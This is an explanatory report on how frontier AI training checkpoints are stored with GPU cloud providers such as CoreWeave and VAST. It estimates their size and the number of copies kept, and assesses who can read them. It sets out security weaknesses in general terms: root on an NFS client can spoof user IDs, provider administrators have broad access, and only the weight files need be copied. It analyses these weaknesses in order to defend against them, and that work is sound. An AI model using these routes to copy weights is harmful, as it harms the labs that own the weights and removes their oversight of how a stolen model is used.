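# Security of frontier AI training checkpoints on storage run by GPU cloud providers

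## What is a training checkpoint, and whose storage does it sit on?

A training checkpoint is a saved copy of an AI model's state during training, from which training can resume. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time, save checkpoints repeatedly during a training run. Some of these companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly all their machines from GPU clouds, which are companies that rent out AI chips (most commonly graphics processing units, or GPUs). GPU clouds include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also have other businesses, and specialists such as CoreWeave, which the industry calls neoclouds. The GPU cloud often also owns the disks beside the rented chips. A complete copy of a very expensive model may therefore be on storage that another company owns and perhaps administers, in which case its security depends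 partly on that company's staff and software.

### What a checkpoint contains

A model of this kind consists of a design, which fixes how its parts connect, and a very large set of learned numbers, the weights. Anyone who has both can run the model. Training begins with more or less random weights. At each step, the training software runs the model on a batch of data, measures the error of its predictions and computes the gradient, which describes how the error would change if each weight were changed slightly. The optimizer, the part of the software that updates the weights, then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

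Most optimizers for large models also keep extra numbers for each weight, the optimizer state. Adam, the best-known of them, keeps two running averages: m, of recent gradients, and v, of their squares. Leaving aside a correction for the first few steps, Adam updates a weight w with gradient g like this:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here η sets the step size, β₁ and β₂ (both slightly below 1) set how slowly the influence of old gradients fades from the averages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A weight changes in large steps when its gradient keeps the same sign and in small steps when the sign keeps flipping. If m and v are lost, the optimizer has to rebuild its averages from zero, which can make training unstable for a while. A checkpoint therefore stores the optimizer state along with the weights, which makes it much larger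 than the finished model. It also stores small items such as the step number and the position in the training data. A thief who doesn't want to continue training can discard most of the checkpoint, because the optimizer state has no other use.

Labs save checkpoints often because large clusters fail often. During training, all the chips usually work in lockstep on the same update, so one failed server stops the whole run. In a hypothetical cluster of 10,000 servers that each fail once every three years on average, there would be about nine failures a day. Each failure loses the work done since the last save, which on average is half the interval between saves. The cluster would therefore lose about four and a half hours of work per day with hourly saves, or about 45 minutes with a save every ten minutes. Labs also use checkpoints to return to an earlier state when training goes wrong and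 to test intermediate versions of the model.

A thief who copies the weights gets most of what the lab paid for. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), citing the company's prospectus, reports that compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and was its largest operating expense. That sum covers serving customers as well as training, so it isn't the cost of a single model, but it gives an idea of the spending a thief avoids. The lab also loses control over how people use the model, because it can't refuse requests, watch for abuse or close accounts on a copy that runs on someone else's machines. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that attackers can get around the guardrails on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and use the models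 to turn published descriptions of software flaws into working attacks. A stolen frontier model could be misused in the same way. A checkpoint from early in training may not have guardrails at all, since labs usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in the process. The lab also cannot recall a stolen copy, which is part of why the research organisation RAND grades the protection of weights on a scale from amateur attackers to the most capable states.

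### The path of a checkpoint

A frontier model is too big for a single chip, so the training software splits it across many GPUs, each holding a slice of the weights and optimizer state. To save a checkpoint, thousands of machines write out their slices at about the same time. CoreWeave's public documentation describes its storage in enough detail to trace a checkpoint through that storage, though a lab may skip stages or change their order.

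The server first copies its slices of the checkpoint from GPU memory into its own main memory. This copy is quick, and the GPUs can resume training while the slower write to disk continues in the background. CoreWeave advertises this as a feature of its storage.

From there the data can go to the server's local disk, a set of fast flash drives. CoreWeave provides up to 60 terabytes of it, depending on the type of server. This storage is only temporary. CoreWeave warns in its storage overview that the disk's contents do not survive a reboot, and a slice that exists only on a failed server can't be used to restart the run.

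The checkpoint then goes to a parallel file system, which spreads storage over many servers so that thousands of machines can read and write the same files at once. When a GPU server fails, a spare one loads the missing slices from those files and joins the run. CoreWeave's *What are the differences between DFS, object storage, and local NVMe* recommends the company's shared file system for checkpoints during a training run within one cluster.

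Checkpoints that the lab wants to keep, or to use in another cluster, go on to an object store. An object store holds whole files under names in "buckets" and accepts web-style requests, so machines in other regions can fetch them. CoreWeave advises customers who need both kinds of storage to keep the lasting copy in the object store and load data from there onto the file system or local disks. The same overview lists checkpoints among the object store's ordinary uses, so some customers may write to it directly and not use the file system. When a GPU server reads an object back, CoreWeave's caching software can leave a copy on that server's local disk.

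CoreWeave's object store has an archive class, which the customer has to choose, and archived data can sit outside the data centre that holds the bucket. Other objects stay within one availability zone (a separate site or group of sites). The store makes no off-site backups, so a lab that wants a second location has to arrange for one. The shared file system automatically takes snapshots, which are frozen views of a volume that keep files readable after someone changes or deletes them.

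### Three storage arrangements

Who administers the storage along this path depends on what the lab has bought. CoreWeave is a useful example because of its documentation and its customers. Nine of the top ten AI model providers use it, according to The Next Web's *CoreWeave signs multi-year Anthropic deal*.

In one arrangement, many tenants (customers of the same provider) share a storage service, and software rather than separate hardware keeps their files apart. CoreWeave's parallel file system, Distributed File Storage, works this way. CoreWeave describes it as shared and multi-tenant and warns that other tenants' activity can slow it down, a sign that customers use the same machines. A customer can reach a volume only from inside the cluster where CoreWeave deployed it. The system runs on software from VAST Data, a New York storage company.

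CoreWeave built and operates AI Object Storage, an object store that accepts the same type of request as Amazon's widely used S3 storage. CoreWeave describes it as a fully managed service and reserves the label "single-tenant" for a different product, so it is reasonable to count it as shared storage too. It has a much wider reach than the file system because machines in any region can use it. This is convenient for a lab with clusters in several places, but it also means that more machines can reach a bucket.

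If a lab keeps a checkpoint on CoreWeave's VAST file system, the checkpoint's security depends on both CoreWeave, which rents out the GPUs, and VAST Data, which supplies the storage software. In November 2025 VAST announced a $1.17 billion agreement that made its software CoreWeave's main data platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vast Data and CoreWeave team up to provide enhanced AI data services* (2025). The agreement covers several years, and such deals normally last three to five, according to Techzine's *VAST Data secures CoreWeave deal for $1.17 billion*. It is very large for VAST, which put its annual revenue at $200 million at the start of 2025.

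A lab that does not want to share hardware can rent a dedicated cluster. CoreWeave's *Dedicated VAST Storage* describes one such product, a VAST cluster for a single customer, housed in a CoreWeave data centre next to that customer's GPUs. It can hold more than 100 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), and customers must order it through CoreWeave's sales staff. The customer has direct access to VAST's management system to set up user accounts, quotas, snapshots and audit logs. This gives the customer much more control than a shared service does, but not sole control. The cluster is in CoreWeave's building and on its network, and VAST, not the customer, manages the encryption keys, according to CoreWeave's security notes for the product. CoreWeave promises separation only from its other customers. It also offers dedicated clusters from other storage vendors, including WEKA, DDN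 and IBM.

In the third arrangement, the lab runs the storage itself on bare metal, meaning rented physical servers whose operating system the customer controls. The lab fills some of these servers with disks, installs the file-system software it chooses and administers the system. The GPU cloud provider still runs the building, power and network, and its technicians can still touch the hardware, but they don't need an account on the storage system. The lab must employ people who can keep a very large storage system running at full speed, which is presumably why some customers choose the other two arrangements.

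"Bare metal" refers only to the servers. A lab can install its own operating system on every GPU machine and still connect those machines to a file system that the provider and VAST maintain.

### What frontier labs rent, and what is known of their storage

The research group Epoch AI finds in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026 are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Oracle owns the chips at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which will probably house OpenAI's largest cluster, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. OpenAI has signed three agreements with CoreWeave since March 2025, worth about $22.4 billion in total. CoreWeave said the latest would provide capacity for training OpenAI's most advanced next-generation models, according to Signal Integrity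 Journal's *CoreWeave Expands Agreement with OpenAI by up to $6.5B*. If that training went ahead as planned, OpenAI has been saving checkpoints inside CoreWeave's data centres, whatever storage it uses there.

Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025 and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. The Next Web reported in April that Anthropic's primary training runs use Amazon's Trainium chips, and Anthropic said that month that it trains and serves Claude on more than a million of them. On 10 April, CoreWeave (2026) announced an agreement with Anthropic for the "development and deployment" of Claude. That could include the large training runs, or only smaller experiments and serving customers.

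Further suppliers may follow. Nscale, a data-centre builder, has a multibillion-dollar deal with Anthropic, according to Deutscher (2026), *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*. But the analyst Nick Patience noted in November that up to $44.6 billion of capacity from Nscale depends on financing that has not yet been found, and that Anthropic may cancel a $34.9 billion contract with another neocloud, Lambda. Anthropic has also started a programme called Anthropic Direct, which Forlini describes as essentially setting up its own data centres, but outside partners will secure and manage the buildings and lease the capacity to Anthropic.

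Google DeepMind, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI mostly get their computing capacity from their parent companies, but the parents also rent some. Nanos and colleagues name Google, Meta and SpaceX as neocloud customers, and Meta expanded its arrangement with CoreWeave in a $21 billion deal in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Coreweave signs multi-year cloud deal with Anthropic to power Claude*. It is unclear whether any of this rented capacity is used to train the labs' frontier models.

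The evidence on storage is much thinner. The best general statement comes from Nanos and colleagues, who are well placed to know because they tested clusters from 25 providers and interviewed both customers and providers. They write that frontier labs take bare-metal clusters, insist on "zero-trust" policies (every request must prove its right to access, even from inside the network) and generally give the neocloud's operators read-only access. But they name no lab in that sentence and do not mention checkpoints. If the read-only access included storage, it would not stop an operator from stealing weights, because copying them only requires reading them. The phrase may well refer to something less sensitive, such as monitoring data.

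OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave, publicly available as CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement*, is subtitled "Bare Metal Environment", which is consistent with SemiAnalysis's account of the servers. In another agreement, apparently with Meta, CoreWeave and its customer define a category of customer data that includes files "stored in the Services", so both expected CoreWeave's systems to hold some of the customer's data. Neither detail shows which storage product the customer uses, or whether it stores checkpoints there.

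No frontier lab appears to have publicly documented its checkpoint storage in any detail. CoreWeave's documentation describes what an ordinary customer gets by default, but a customer that spends billions of dollars can negotiate something else. The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI runs its own file system in CoreWeave's data centers, rents a dedicated VAST cluster, or uses the shared services for only some checkpoints.

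## How many full copies does a training run leave, and how large are they?

The amount of data a lab has to protect depends on the size of each checkpoint and how many it keeps. The size can be worked out with simple arithmetic, but the number kept depends on the lab's policy, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published. The best evidence therefore comes from other model developers and from companies that build storage for them.

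### The size of one checkpoint

Engineers estimate the size by counting the bytes they have to store for each weight. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, do this for a model trained with the Adam optimizer. The chips do most of their arithmetic on 16-bit weights, which take 2 bytes each, because this is faster and uses less memory. But 16-bit numbers are coarse. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008. If the optimizer adds 0.001 to a weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1 and the update is lost. The optimizer therefore keeps a second copy of every weight at 32 bits (4 bytes) and applies its updates to that copy. Adam's two running averages, m and v, take 4 bytes each. For a model with one trillion weights, this adds up as follows:

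| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per weight | Size for one trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's two averages | 8 | 8 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

Running the model requires only the first 2 TB. *LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same ratio, with a checkpoint at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model.

Measured checkpoints come close to this estimate. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) describes the training of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights, on a cluster that Lablup's software manages. Each save wrote 1,295 GB, or 12.7 bytes per weight. In its storage benchmark, MLPerf Storage, the industry consortium MLCommons assumes a checkpoint of 5.29 TB for a model with 405 billion weights and 15 TB for one with a trillion. Optimizer state makes up 13.2 TB of the 15 TB and presumably includes the 32-bit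 copy.

A checkpoint's size does not grow with the number of GPUs. Large clusters usually train several replicas of the model at once, each on different data, but all hold the same weights and optimizer state. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta in which only one replica writes the weights and optimizer state to storage.

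A thief may not have to copy all 14 TB to get the useful 2 TB of weights. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes ByteDance's checkpoint software, in which each training process writes its weights and its optimizer state to different files. Someone with access to the directory could copy only the weight files.

Some training software leaves the 16-bit weights out of its checkpoints because it can recreate them from the 32-bit copy. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, from the Allen Institute for AI. Its checkpoints take 12 bytes per weight, or 12 TB for the trillion-weight model. From such a checkpoint, a thief would copy the 4 TB of 32-bit weights and round them to 16 bits.

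Newer number formats do little to shrink the checkpoint. Olmo-core can train with MXFP8, an 8-bit format in which each block of numbers shares a scale factor, but it keeps the weights at 32 bits and derives the 8-bit versions from them. The formats do shrink the copy a thief needs, to about 1 TB for the trillion-weight model at 8 bits. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, used a 4-bit format for part of the computation in its model, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). In that format, 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale, so each number takes 4.5 bits on average, and a trillion-weight model stored entirely this way would take about 0.56 TB. Rounding a model that far can make it less capable, especially if its developer didn't train it for such a format.

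A change of optimizer makes more difference. Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, keeps one running average per weight and not two. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) gives a formula for a model that uses both, which with 16-bit and 32-bit numbers comes to:

size in bytes ≈ 2P + 4 × (2P_M + 3P_A)

P is the number of weights, P_M is the number updated by Muon, and P_A is the number updated by AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The trillion-weight model comes to 14 TB again with AdamW alone, and to 10 TB with Muon alone. The formula comes from a run that used Muon for some weights and AdamW for the others, which gives a size in between.

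### How often large clusters fail

The best-known record of cluster failures is from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B in 2024, on up to 16,384 GPUs. Han and colleagues count 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected, or one unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) puts Meta's hardware failures at one every 2.78 hours, but that figure is 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, so it probably includes planned ones.

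Hardware seems to have become more reliable since then, while clusters have grown. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server has eight GPUs, as is usual, the rate per server is about 40% lower than in the Llama 3 run, but the cluster is twice as large, so the job is still interrupted about once every 2.6 hours.

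Salpekar and colleagues give a failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, but it isn't clear how firm this number is, because they call it an estimate in one place and production data in another. Their own smaller job had a much lower rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers, which works out at one every 50 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. MLCommons, extrapolating from Llama 3, arrives at roughly one every 30 minutes. Google Cloud's *Train large-scale machine learning models on GKE with Multi-Tier Checkpointing* warns customers that large jobs may face interruptions hourly.

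Small clusters can run much longer without a failure than large ones. Solar Open trained on 60 servers with 480 GPUs, and its runs ended abnormally once every 56.2 hours on average. Per server, its failure rate was about three times that of Meta's 32,000-GPU job. The cluster used NVIDIA's B200 chips soon after their release, and early compatibility problems may explain part of the difference.

### How often to save

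Saving has a cost too, at least if training pauses for it. Let T be the interval between saves, δ the length of the pause and M the mean time between failures. The share of time that the cluster wastes is then roughly:

δ/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work lost to failures, on average half an interval every M. A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the Young/Daly formula:

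T = √(2δM)

The time it takes to restart after a failure is not in the formula because it is the same for any interval.

The best checkpoint interval for the trillion-weight model depends on how long each save takes. In the 2026 round of MLPerf Storage, a system from Everpure (formerly Pure Storage) wrote checkpoints at 877.52 GiB per second, according to Techzine. That was the highest figure in the round, and StorageReview notes that MLCommons audited the vendors' results. At this speed, a 14 TB checkpoint takes about 15 seconds to save. With Llama 3's failure rate, M is about 11,100 seconds, so the best interval is √(2 × 15 × 11,100) ≈ 580 seconds, or a little under ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, the best interval is 180 seconds. Saving and lost work together would then waste about 5% of the cluster's time in the first case and 17% in the second.

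These figures assume that the GPUs wait until the whole checkpoint is in storage. If they wait only for the copy into the servers' main memory, the pause is much shorter, and so is the best interval between checkpoints. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* puts that interval at four minutes for a model the size of Llama 3 405B, with a pause of 2.5 seconds.

In practice, developers may save less often than the formula recommends. Lablup estimates that each save in the main phase of Solar Open's training took 18 seconds. With 56.2 hours between failures, the best interval would have been 45 minutes, but the median was 2 hours and 13 minutes. Lablup estimates that 2.2% of training time was wasted in total, compared with a minimum of about 1.3% by the same formula. When failures are rare, an interval three times too long wastes little extra time, and it leaves a third as many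 copies. In the last phase of training, the developers shortened the interval to 81.5 minutes, which brought the waste to within 0.1 percentage points of the minimum.

### What developers save and keep

A training run can recover from most failures using checkpoints stored inside the cluster. Google Cloud's multi-tier checkpointing keeps one copy on the server that made it, another on a different server in the cluster, and a backup in Cloud Storage, Google's object store, in case no copy in the cluster survives. Google Cloud reports that the system raised the useful output of a job on 35,000 of its own chips by 6.59%.

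TierCheck, which Han and colleagues tested on models of up to 40 billion weights, has the same three levels. It saves small compressed updates to memory very often and sends full checkpoints to remote storage much less often. It deletes old copies from memory to free space for training, but only after the corresponding full checkpoint is safely in remote storage. The lasting copies are therefore in remote storage rather than on the cluster's own servers.

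Meta's system for 100,000 GPUs also stores fewer copies than you would expect from its failure rate. The cluster may fail every 18 minutes, but the system normally writes a checkpoint to remote storage every 100 training steps. At about 20 seconds a step, that is one checkpoint every 33 minutes, or about 43 a day. This works because a failed replica copies its state from a healthy one, and the stored checkpoint is used to restart the whole system.

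MLCommons assumes far more frequent saves, based on a rule of thumb that a cluster should save about 20 times between failures. This comes to 155 checkpoints a day for a cluster of 16,000 chips. For 100,000 chips, it comes to 967 a day, or one every minute and a half. If each checkpoint is 15 TB, the larger cluster would write more than 14 petabytes (PB) a day. But these are targets for testing storage equipment, and Meta's actual figure at the same scale is less than a twentieth as high.

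There is less evidence on what developers keep. ByteDance keeps every checkpoint file. Wan and colleagues write that the files "must be preserved for traceability", so that engineers can go back to any point in a run. Evaluation jobs usually download a new checkpoint soon after it is saved, and after that hardly anyone reads it unless something goes wrong in training. ByteDance's system therefore moves older checkpoints from flash drives to cheaper hard disks. The file paths stay the same, so anyone who could open a file before the move still can. The whole storage system holds hundreds of petabytes.

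Solar Open is the closest published parallel to a lab using provider-operated storage. Upstage developed the model, SK Telecom ran the cloud, and the checkpoints went to a system from VAST Data, the vendor behind CoreWeave's file system. Lablup detected 523 saves in 55 days, which at 1.3 TB each is about 680 TB. Stored data grew by only about 510 TB, mainly because of checkpoints. Unless someone also deleted a lot of other data during that time, the developers must have deleted at least a quarter of the checkpoints, but they probably kept several hundred.

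### Counting the copies

A frontier training run can last for months. If a lab saves the trillion-weight model once an hour for 90 days, it makes 2,160 checkpoints with a total size of about 30 PB. If it keeps only one a day, it has 90 checkpoints totaling 1.3 PB. The table compares these totals with those for the intervals that developers and MLCommons report, using the same model and the same 90 days.

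| Interval | Source of the interval | Checkpoints | Total size | 16-bit weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Hourly saves, one a day kept | 90 | 1.3 PB | 0.2 PB |
| 2.2 hours | Solar Open, from Lablup | 970 | 14 PB | 1.9 PB |
| 1 hour | Round figure | 2,160 | 30 PB | 4.3 PB |
| 33 minutes | Meta, from Salpekar and colleagues | 3,890 | 54 PB | 7.8 PB |
| 1.5 minutes | Target for 100,000 chips, from MLCommons | 87,000 | 1,200 PB | 170 PB |

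Nobody is likely to keep everything in the last row. A rich lab could store any of the other totals, since a single dedicated VAST cluster at CoreWeave can hold more than 100 PB. Keeping every hourly checkpoint would fill less than a third of such a cluster.

Keeping one checkpoint a day instead of one an hour cuts the storage bill by a factor of 24, but it still leaves 90 complete copies of the model at different stages of training. A thief could run any of them. The early ones would be poor models, but nine come from the last tenth of the run, when the model is probably close to its final quality. Hourly saves with no deletion would leave 216 of these late copies. All these numbers are based on the assumption that a checkpoint is gone once the lab deletes it, but snapshots and backups can preserve deleted checkpoints.

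### Copies made outside pre-training

Training continues to produce copies after pre-training, its long first stage. In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions, reason and refuse harmful requests. They often try several versions, each starting from a complete copy of the pre-trained model and producing its own checkpoints. A lab that ran 20 such experiments and kept just the 16-bit weights from each would have 20 more copies of the trillion-weight model, taking up only 40 TB. These copies would be easy to overlook among many petabytes of stored data, but they may be closer to the finished product than anything from pre-training.

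ByteDance's figures give an idea of how much traffic these later stages cause. Over six months, Wan and colleagues counted about 34,800 times that a job on ByteDance's platform loaded a checkpoint onto a different arrangement of GPUs from the one that saved it. Only 5% of these loads were to resume pre-training, while 38% were to pass a model on to another stage and 57% were for evaluation. The count covers models of all sizes and leaves out restarts on an unchanged arrangement, so it exaggerates the share of evaluation and post-training. But it shows that many jobs load checkpoints that other jobs saved.

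Some of these transfers used to leave an extra copy. ByteDance's engineers ran separate jobs that downloaded a checkpoint, rearranged it for the new set of GPUs and uploaded the result as a new checkpoint. ByteCheckpoint rearranges the data while loading it, so it doesn't need the extra copy. Labs with older tools may still make these copies.

Reinforcement learning can put copies of the weights at other sites. In this kind of post-training, a model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating the attempts takes over 70% of the time and suits different hardware from updating the weights. Developers therefore often use separate clusters for the two jobs. Each cluster then holds a copy of the model, and the one that generates attempts needs the new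 weights after every update.

These updates don't have to pass through storage. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which the training GPUs send new weights over a fast network directly to the GPUs that run the model. According to *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), software for Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, can update thousands of GPUs in about 20 seconds, also without needing a file on disk.

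When the clusters have no such direct connection, storage is a convenient way to pass weights between them. All the methods that *AReaL-DTE* (2026) compares use storage when training and generation are in different clusters. Cursor also used storage for Composer 2, a commercial model with 1.04 trillion weights. After every training step, the training cluster uploaded the changes to a shared Amazon S3 bucket, and clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded the changes and rebuilt the new weights. Cursor ran this part of the work with Fireworks AI. The production job used GPUs in three regions.

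Cursor uploaded only the changes because they are small, a few gigabytes per step. Updates in reinforcement learning are tiny, and most disappear when the software rounds the weights to 16 bits. This rounding is also why a 32-bit copy is necessary. Jiang and colleagues found that at most 1.2% of the 16-bit values changed in a step across six open-weight models.

A few gigabytes of changes are of little use without the version of the model they apply to. But someone who has one full version and every set of changes since can rebuild the model as it was after any later step, as Cursor's clusters did. For security purposes, a bucket that contains both holds a full copy of the model for every step since that version, even though it may be barely larger than a single copy.

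Evaluation during reinforcement learning adds more copies. Whenever Cursor wanted to test the model, it moved some GPUs to a temporary deployment and sent the checkpoint across regions from the training cluster to that deployment.

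## Who can read a checkpoint on the provider's storage?

Besides the lab's own staff, the provider's administrators can usually read a checkpoint on provider-operated storage. The storage vendor's engineers probably can too, because they maintain the software that enforces the access rules. Other tenants and data-centre technicians are not supposed to have any access. A lab needs a log of reads to find out who has read its checkpoints, and the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius provide one only if the customer switches it on or asks for it.

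### File permissions on network storage

On an ordinary Linux computer, each file belongs to a user, identified by a number called the user ID. The file's permissions set whether its owner, a group of users and everyone else may read or change it. Suppose a training job runs as user 5001 and saves checkpoints that only user 5001 may read. If user 6002 tries to open one, the operating system compares the two numbers and denies access. The administrator account, root, has user ID 0 and can bypass the permissions.

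A shared file system stores checkpoints on separate servers, and the GPU machines read them over a network. Many clusters use the Network File System (NFS) protocol, which CoreWeave's *Protocols and access* describes as suitable for most AI training. According to *NFS Configuration*, a guide from the backup company CloudCasa, the GPU machine, called the client, sends the requesting program's user ID and group ID with each read or write request. The storage server then checks those IDs against the file's permissions.

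In this basic form of NFS, the server cannot verify the user ID and relies on the client's operating system to send the right one. Red Hat's *File Permissions* warns that anyone logged in as root on a client can switch to another user's account and open that user's files. An attacker who gains root on one GPU machine could therefore switch to user 5001 and read every checkpoint in the job's directory, including the parts that other machines wrote.

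Many NFS servers have a setting called root squashing, which treats requests from root (user ID 0) as coming from an unprivileged user. Red Hat's system has it on by default. Amazon's EFS file service has it off, according to AWS's *Network File System (NFS) level users, groups, and permissions*. NetApp's *Access control with NFS export policies* recommends letting root keep its powers only on a few tightly controlled machines, but the service it covers allows root access by default. Root squashing offers little protection for a checkpoint because root on a client can switch to the user ID that owns the files, such as 5001, even with the setting on.

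With basic NFS, access depends mostly on which machines can connect. NetApp's rules list client addresses and give each either read-only or read-write access. A stronger option is Kerberos, in which users prove their identity with a cryptographic ticket from a separate server. CoreWeave supports Kerberos on Dedicated VAST, its single-customer storage clusters, but the customer has to set it up. Kerberos would stop a client from inventing a user ID, but someone with root access on a machine running the training job could still steal the job's ticket or copy the weights from memory.

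File permissions protect the users of a storage system from one another, but not from its administrators, who configure the software that checks those permissions. An administrator can typically change a file's owner, create an account that may read everything, allow another machine to connect, or copy a whole volume to a different cluster. Someone with root access to the storage servers may be able to read the data without going through the permission check.

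### The lab's own staff and jobs

A training job has to write checkpoints and read them back, so its account has full access to them. Evaluation and post-training jobs also need to read checkpoints, and they accounted for most of the checkpoint loads that Wan and colleagues counted at ByteDance. Anyone at the lab who can start a job under one of these accounts gets the same access, as does any code the job runs, including third-party libraries.

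On Dedicated VAST, the lab manages its own accounts, and each account's permissions control which directories its user can access and which operations they can perform, according to CoreWeave's *Cluster management*. The lab can link these accounts to its existing login system, such as Okta. The same account can work for both NFS and S3-style requests, so a mistake in its permissions can expose files through both.

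Each request to CoreWeave's object store comes with an access key, and a stolen key works until it expires or someone revokes it. For production work, CoreWeave recommends temporary keys that expire after 30 minutes. A job gets one by proving its identity through the lab's login system. CoreWeave also encrypts the local disks where its caching software leaves copies of objects. Root on a running server can presumably still read those copies unless the customer supplies its own encryption key, which CoreWeave says prevents this.

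It therefore matters who has root on the GPU servers. On bare metal, the lab does. For its managed service, CoreWeave lists the operating system and hardware drivers among its own responsibilities, so its software, and perhaps some of its staff, may have root on the machines that open the lab's checkpoints. Crusoe, another GPU cloud, provides and maintains the basic operating system image in its managed service.

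If someone at the lab stole a checkpoint, the storage provider would have little reason to notice, since the request would come from a valid account. The lab might not notice either, because its evaluation jobs also read complete sets of weights. To detect the theft, the lab would have to spot an unusual account, machine or time of day.

### CoreWeave's and VAST's administrators

Cloud providers divide security duties with their customers under a shared responsibility model. The US National Security Agency's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) describes the general division, in which the provider secures the hardware and the platform, while the customer configures the service and sets its access policies. Dedicated VAST involves a third party, VAST, which also does some of the work. The duties in the table come from CoreWeave's guides to the product, and the last column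 is an inference about how each could affect a checkpoint.

| Duty | Who has it | How it could affect a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| User accounts and permissions | Customer | An administrator could create an account that reads every file |
| Audit logging | Customer | If logging is off, nobody can look up past reads |
| Network access to the storage | CoreWeave | CoreWeave could connect another machine |
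| Software upgrades | CoreWeave, VAST and customer | A malicious upgrade could copy files |
| Monitoring of software and cluster health | VAST and customer | VAST's engineers may have a way to log in |
| Encryption keys | VAST | Disk encryption may not stop someone who controls the storage software |
| Hardware health | CoreWeave and VAST | Technicians can reach running servers |

CoreWeave creates the first administrator account and gives the customer its password. After that, the customer has full control of user management, according to CoreWeave's *Get started with Dedicated VAST*. But neither this guide nor the ones on security and cluster management explain whether CoreWeave or VAST also keeps an administrator account. CoreWeave describes the accounts it first creates as "scoped to your tenant", so there may be a higher level of access that the customer doesn't have.

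CoreWeave could also reach the checkpoints through the network, because it decides which machines can connect to the storage cluster. If the lab uses NFS without Kerberos, a CoreWeave engineer could in principle connect an extra machine, send user ID 5001 and read the checkpoints. A list of allowed client addresses would make this harder, but someone who controls the network may be able to give the extra machine an address on the list.

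The customer has more say over upgrades, and helps schedule and approve new software before CoreWeave and VAST install it. This prevents surprises, but the customer may still be unable to check what the new software does. A lab that approves a VAST upgrade is trusting VAST's developers much as it trusts the maker of its operating system.

The provider has more of the duties on shared services. CoreWeave's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes the company responsible for storage infrastructure in general. CoreWeave says that neither users nor operators can access the encryption keys on Distributed File Storage, its shared file system. That stops an operator from taking a key, but the system decrypts files automatically when an authorised user reads them, so an operator who can grant a user access doesn't need the key to get at the files.

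The barriers to staff access that CoreWeave describes publicly are mostly rules. According to CoreWeave's *Security & Compliance*, all employees sign non-disclosure agreements and can access customer data only "as needed for critical operations". CoreWeave also limits access to sensitive data by employee role. It doesn't define a critical operation, explain who decides that one is under way, or mention telling the customer afterwards.

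Large customers can negotiate stricter terms. In its 2025 contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave agrees not to access OpenAI's data except to comply with the law or a binding legal demand, and it must give written notice first. The contract makes no exception for ordinary maintenance. CoreWeave's contract with Meta lets it access data "as necessary to provide the Services", which could include repairing a damaged file system. Meta can limit or end CoreWeave's access to its data if it reasonably concludes that CoreWeave has broken the agreement. This right suggests that CoreWeave has access to begin with.

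The two contracts also differ in what a breach would cost CoreWeave. The OpenAI contract caps its liability for failing to meet the agreed security standards but not for breaking confidentiality. The Meta contract also leaves liability for breaking confidentiality uncapped, but it specifies that a breach of its data and security sections doesn't count as a breach of confidentiality. An engineer who copied OpenAI's weights could therefore expose CoreWeave to very large damages, which gives the company a strong reason to control its staff. But the OpenAI contract doesn't physically prevent copying, and CoreWeave published it without the exhibit that contains the security standards.

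### The storage vendor

VAST's engineers may have as much access as CoreWeave's, but there is less public documentation of it. VAST shares responsibility for the health of the software and hardware on Dedicated VAST. This requires at least monitoring data, and fixing a serious fault may require logging in to the storage servers. CoreWeave doesn't explain in its guides how VAST's engineers connect, whether the customer approves each session, or whether anyone records what they do. Customers can ask their account team for CoreWeave's formal responsibility document for the product, which may contain the answers.

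Under the two contracts, CoreWeave needs OpenAI's approval to use subcontractors for any core part of the service, and Meta's approval to use any subcontractor at all. CoreWeave remains responsible to OpenAI for whatever its subcontractors do. The OpenAI contract lists subcontractors that OpenAI had already approved, but CoreWeave removed their names from the published version, so readers can't tell whether VAST is one of them.

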